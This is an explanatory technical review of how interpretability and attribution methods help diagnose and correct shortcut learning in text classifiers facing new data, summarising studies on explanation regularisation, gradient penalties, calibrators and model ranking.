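A different test helps when a classifier seems to lack a useful feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* retrains only the last layer of a network, on held-out data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the retrained layer does well, the earlier layers already represented the features the task needs, and the original last layer gave them too little weight. A poor result is harder to interpret, because there may have been too few texts for retraining.

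### Which of two equivalent features a classifier learns

A and B perform equally well on the available comments, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal et al., 2022) uses a public dataset built around this ambiguity. In its training sentences, a linguistic property, such as the presence of an adjective, and the word "the" both always go with the positive label, so a model can score 100% using either. The test sentences separate the two, so accuracy on them shows which one the model learned.

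For a simple probe, it is possible to work out the winner in advance. Suppose one feature shifts a text's activations by +a or −a and another shifts them by +b or −b, where a and b are vectors. In the training data the features always agree, so one class has the mean activation a + b and the other −a − b. A probe that uses the difference between the class means points along a + b. On a new text where the features disagree, with activation a − b, its score is

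(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, so the probe follows the first feature. It follows whichever feature moves the activations more, regardless of which one the developer intended.

Informal experiments on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, suggest that something similar holds more generally. They covered 37 properties of text, including language, tone, jargon and whether a passage contains a lie. The training data confounded the two properties in each usable pair. For example, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose, and in that case the test passages were Spanish prose and English code. Each of the 663 pairs was confounded in both possible directions, which gave 1,326 contests between properties.

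A single number per property, its strength, predicted most of the outcomes:

preference for property i over property j ≈ sᵢ − sⱼ

Strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which property would win a left-out pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% of the time for fully fine-tuned models. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, which is a problem for training classifiers to detect them. If all the harmful examples in a dataset also share a style, the classifier may well learn the style instead.

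The strengths for probes closely followed the size of the activation difference, as in the calculation above. Those for fine-tuned models followed it less closely, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.63. A probe and a fine-tuned classifier can therefore learn different things from the same flawed data. When two properties were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the fine-tuned model used.

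Counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. When a whole third group was added, such as English code labelled as code, the classifier handled the missing fourth group correctly in 69% of cases. The failures mostly involved lies or similar properties paired with a much stronger property.

These results call for some caution. A language model wrote the passages, and AI tools did much of the experimental work. The person who designed the experiments was fairly confident in the overall picture but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

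### Rewarding a classifier for using plausible words

If a classifier can learn either of two features, one could try to push it towards the right one during training. Explanation regularisation does this with texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ · explanation loss

where the explanation loss measures how far the classifier's attributions are from the marked words, and λ sets how much this matters. Earlier studies had reported better results on new datasets and credited them to greater reliance on plausible words.

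Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested that account in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained sentiment classifiers on short sentences from film reviews and evaluated them on longer film reviews, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews, with 15 random seeds per version. In the main version, the explanation loss used the attention weights in the network's top layer.

They then measured reliance with attribution methods not used in training. This matters because a network can lower the explanation loss by changing its top-layer attention while still relying on the same words. They measured agreement as the AUC for ranking marked words above unmarked ones. It rose from 36% to 79% for top-layer attention but hardly changed for DecompX, a method that traces contributions through the whole network.

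| Training | Agreement of DecompX with marked words | F1, familiar source | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp | F1, IMDB | F1, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| guided through top-layer attention | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| forced to match the marked words across all layers | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

The guided classifiers did slightly better on all four new datasets without relying noticeably more on the marked words, so greater reliance doesn't seem to have caused the gains. Much of the improvement in the averages came from fewer runs turning out badly. Only the gain on Yelp is more than twice its standard error, by a rough calculation from the reported spread between runs.

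For the last row, the researchers calculated the explanation loss with attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers, and required the loss to stay close to its minimum. This did change which words the classifiers used, and F1 fell on every dataset.

F1 fell by 3.3 points on the familiar source and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the new ones, so the constraint seems to have made the classifiers worse in general. This is not evidence that plausible words transfer badly. The marked words also came from a heuristic applied to the original annotations, and forcing a network to use only those words may remove context it needs, so a milder constraint might do better.

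Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a way to pick the best runs without labelled texts from the new datasets. Neither F1 on the familiar source nor agreement with the marked words was clearly related to F1 on new reviews, and measuring agreement on the new reviews didn't help either. These results cover only sentiment and a single pretrained model, but they are a direct warning against choosing a classifier because its explanations look sensible.

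### Penalising known shortcuts

Guidance can also work in the opposite direction, by marking words that the classifier should not use. An established method penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the marked inputs. A small gradient at one training example doesn't guarantee much, since it may become large after a slight change to the same inputs. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find nearby:

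loss = classification loss + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for relevant ones, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and the maximum runs over small changes ξ. Words can't change by small amounts, so for text the researchers replace words known to be irrelevant with others from a list.

The text experiment puts "spielberg" at the start of every positive IMDB training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Each test review gets one of the two words at random. The table gives average accuracy across the groups of reviews and accuracy on the worst group.

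| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| gradient penalty at the training text only | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| largest gradient over random word swaps | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| largest gradient found by a targeted search | 86.8% | 83.0% |

The ordinary classifier almost always followed the planted word, so it was right only when the word matched the review. The targeted search recovered most of the lost accuracy, although its worst-group accuracy varied by 12 points between runs.

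Guidance clearly improved results here after the correlation changed, whereas in Ferreira and colleagues' study any improvement was unclear. This is probably because Ghitu and colleagues knew that the two names would stop predicting the label, since they had designed the test that way. Marking a word as plausible is much weaker evidence of whether a classifier needs to rely on it more.

Anyone with that knowledge could also delete the two names from the training reviews without using explanations, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include this option. Penalties are more useful where deletion is impractical, as with an irrelevant region of an image. In the image experiments, masks that were too large did the most harm because they also covered relevant features. The reviews all come from IMDB, so the result shows that a classifier can ignore a known cue but doesn't show that it will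 work on another source.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

A developer who can't retrain a model may still want to know when to trust it. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, train a second model, a calibrator, to predict from an explanation whether the original model's answer is correct. It works as follows:

1. Collect 500 labelled examples from the new source and record whether the original model gets each one right.
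2. Compute LIME or SHAP scores for every word.
3. Add up the scores of words with the same property, such as all proper nouns in the question.
4. Train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from these sums whether the answer is right.

The reasoning is that a model that ignores the names in a question has probably not understood it. Most of the tests used a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage, and the rest used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another.

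The most important comparison is with a calibrator that uses the same word properties but no attributions. The table shows how often each calibrator correctly predicted whether the model was right.

| New dataset | Model's own confidence | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with LIME scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv (questions with a misleading extra sentence) | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
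| TriviaQA (questions about web text) | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several steps) | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC (do these sentences mean the same?) | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

LIME scores helped on every dataset, but the gain was less than two points on four of the five. The exception was SQuAD-Adv, where each passage contains an added sentence meant to mislead the model. Attributions may be especially useful there because they can show that the model relied on the wrong sentence. When the calibrator used attributions, the quarter of SQuAD-Adv answers it rated most reliable had an average F1 of 92.3, compared with 82.9 when it did not.

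The large improvements over the model's own confidence on QNLI and MRPC came almost entirely from the other information. Both tasks have only two labels, so predicting whether the model is right amounts to doing the task, and 500 examples are enough to learn a fair amount about it. Fine-tuning the original model on the same examples gave 80.7% on QNLI and 79.1% on MRPC, better than any calibrator. For question answering, the researchers measured how well each approach chose which questions to answer. Fine-tuning did better on two of the three datasets, and the calibrator did slightly better on the third, TriviaQA.

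A calibrator, like the model it checks, can fail on data unlike its training data. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA still helped on HotpotQA, and vice versa. But one trained on SQuAD-Adv did worse on both datasets than the model's own confidence, presumably because it had learned to recognize the particular kind of adversarial example in SQuAD-Adv.

*CATfOOD* (2023) extends the approach to attention-based and gradient-based explanations. It also gives the calibrator information about the meaning of the highest-scoring words, as well as their grammatical type.

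### Predicting which classifier will do better

A developer choosing between several classifiers needs to know how they rank, rather than whether each answer is correct. Singhal and colleagues tried to rank models by their accuracy on a new dataset using only ten examples from it. They represented each suspected weakness with a factor, a number computed from the attributions. For example, if a model tends to predict that two sentences mean the same whenever they share words, the factor could be its average attribution on the words that change places from one sentence to the other. They averaged the factor over the ten examples and predicted that the models with the highest values would do worst.

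The obvious alternative is to label the ten examples and count how many each model gets right. The table shows how often each approach ranked a pair of models correctly, with 50% expected by chance. PAWS contains pairs of sentences with swapped words. In HANS, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and its two parts test different ways a model might rely on that overlap.

| New dataset | Accuracy on ten examples | Best factor designed for the dataset | General factors |
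|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 57–74% |
| HANS, subsequence | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50–69% |
| HANS, constituent | 81.6% | 87.1% | 51–75% |

The best factors did 0.7 to 5.5 points better than labelling ten examples, but designing them required knowing how the new data would cause the models to make mistakes. Even with that knowledge, a second factor designed for PAWS was right only 76.2% of the time. General factors, which require no such knowledge, did much worse than labelling ten examples.

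Factors have the advantage that they need no labels and can detect small differences between models. On the dataset with "the" and the linguistic properties, two models had accuracies of 95% and 98%. Ranking them with ten labeled examples gave the correct order 58% of the time, while ranking them with the factor always gave the correct order.

The experiment also made the task easier because most of the models shared an architecture and differed in how much of the new data the researchers had mixed into their training, which probably changed the behavior that the factors measure. Results were erratic when the architectures differed. On PAWS, ranking models by one factor identified the more accurate model 0% of the time when comparing a RoBERTa model with 69.7% accuracy to an ELECTRA model with 80.5%, but 99.6% of the time when comparing the same ELECTRA model to a RoBERTa model with 82.9%.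 The ranking almost always put RoBERTa first, so the factor reflected a consistent difference between the architectures that had little to do with which model was better.

Model confidence was not an adequate substitute for explanations. On PAWS, ranking models by confidence gave the correct order in only 9.2% of comparisons, so the more confident model was usually the worse one.

### Prediction without a cause

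A feature can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined many models trained on two artificial tasks, one of which involved matching brackets. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would apply a hierarchical rule to new inputs, even where causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed that behaviour. The patterns may have been a by-product of whatever produced the behaviour.

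This is useful for forecasting but risky as a guide to repairs, because removing such a pattern might make the model worse or change nothing. The forecast also requires a population of similar models whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, which few developers of text classifiers have. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model could allow predictions about unfamiliar data, but describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods.

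The explainer, like the classifier, may work less well on unfamiliar data, which would make explanations of the new texts less reliable. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a small network, then gradually changed the network's inputs. The further the inputs moved from the original data, the worse the autoencoder reconstructed the activations and the less faithful its explanations became. Adapting the explainer to the new inputs almost removed the problem in this small network. A developer using SAE features on texts from a new source should at least compare the reconstruction error on those texts with the error on the training texts. If the error is much higher on the new texts, the features may poorly describe what the classifier is doing there.

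Building the explanation into the classifier reduces dependence on a separate explainer. In a select-then-predict model, one part chooses some of the words and another assigns the label from those words alone. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) tested two such models on six pairs of datasets and concluded that they can be used on new domains. The explanation is faithful on text from any source in the sense that the omitted words can't directly affect the second part. The selection may still be bad, and checking that requires labelled texts from the new source.
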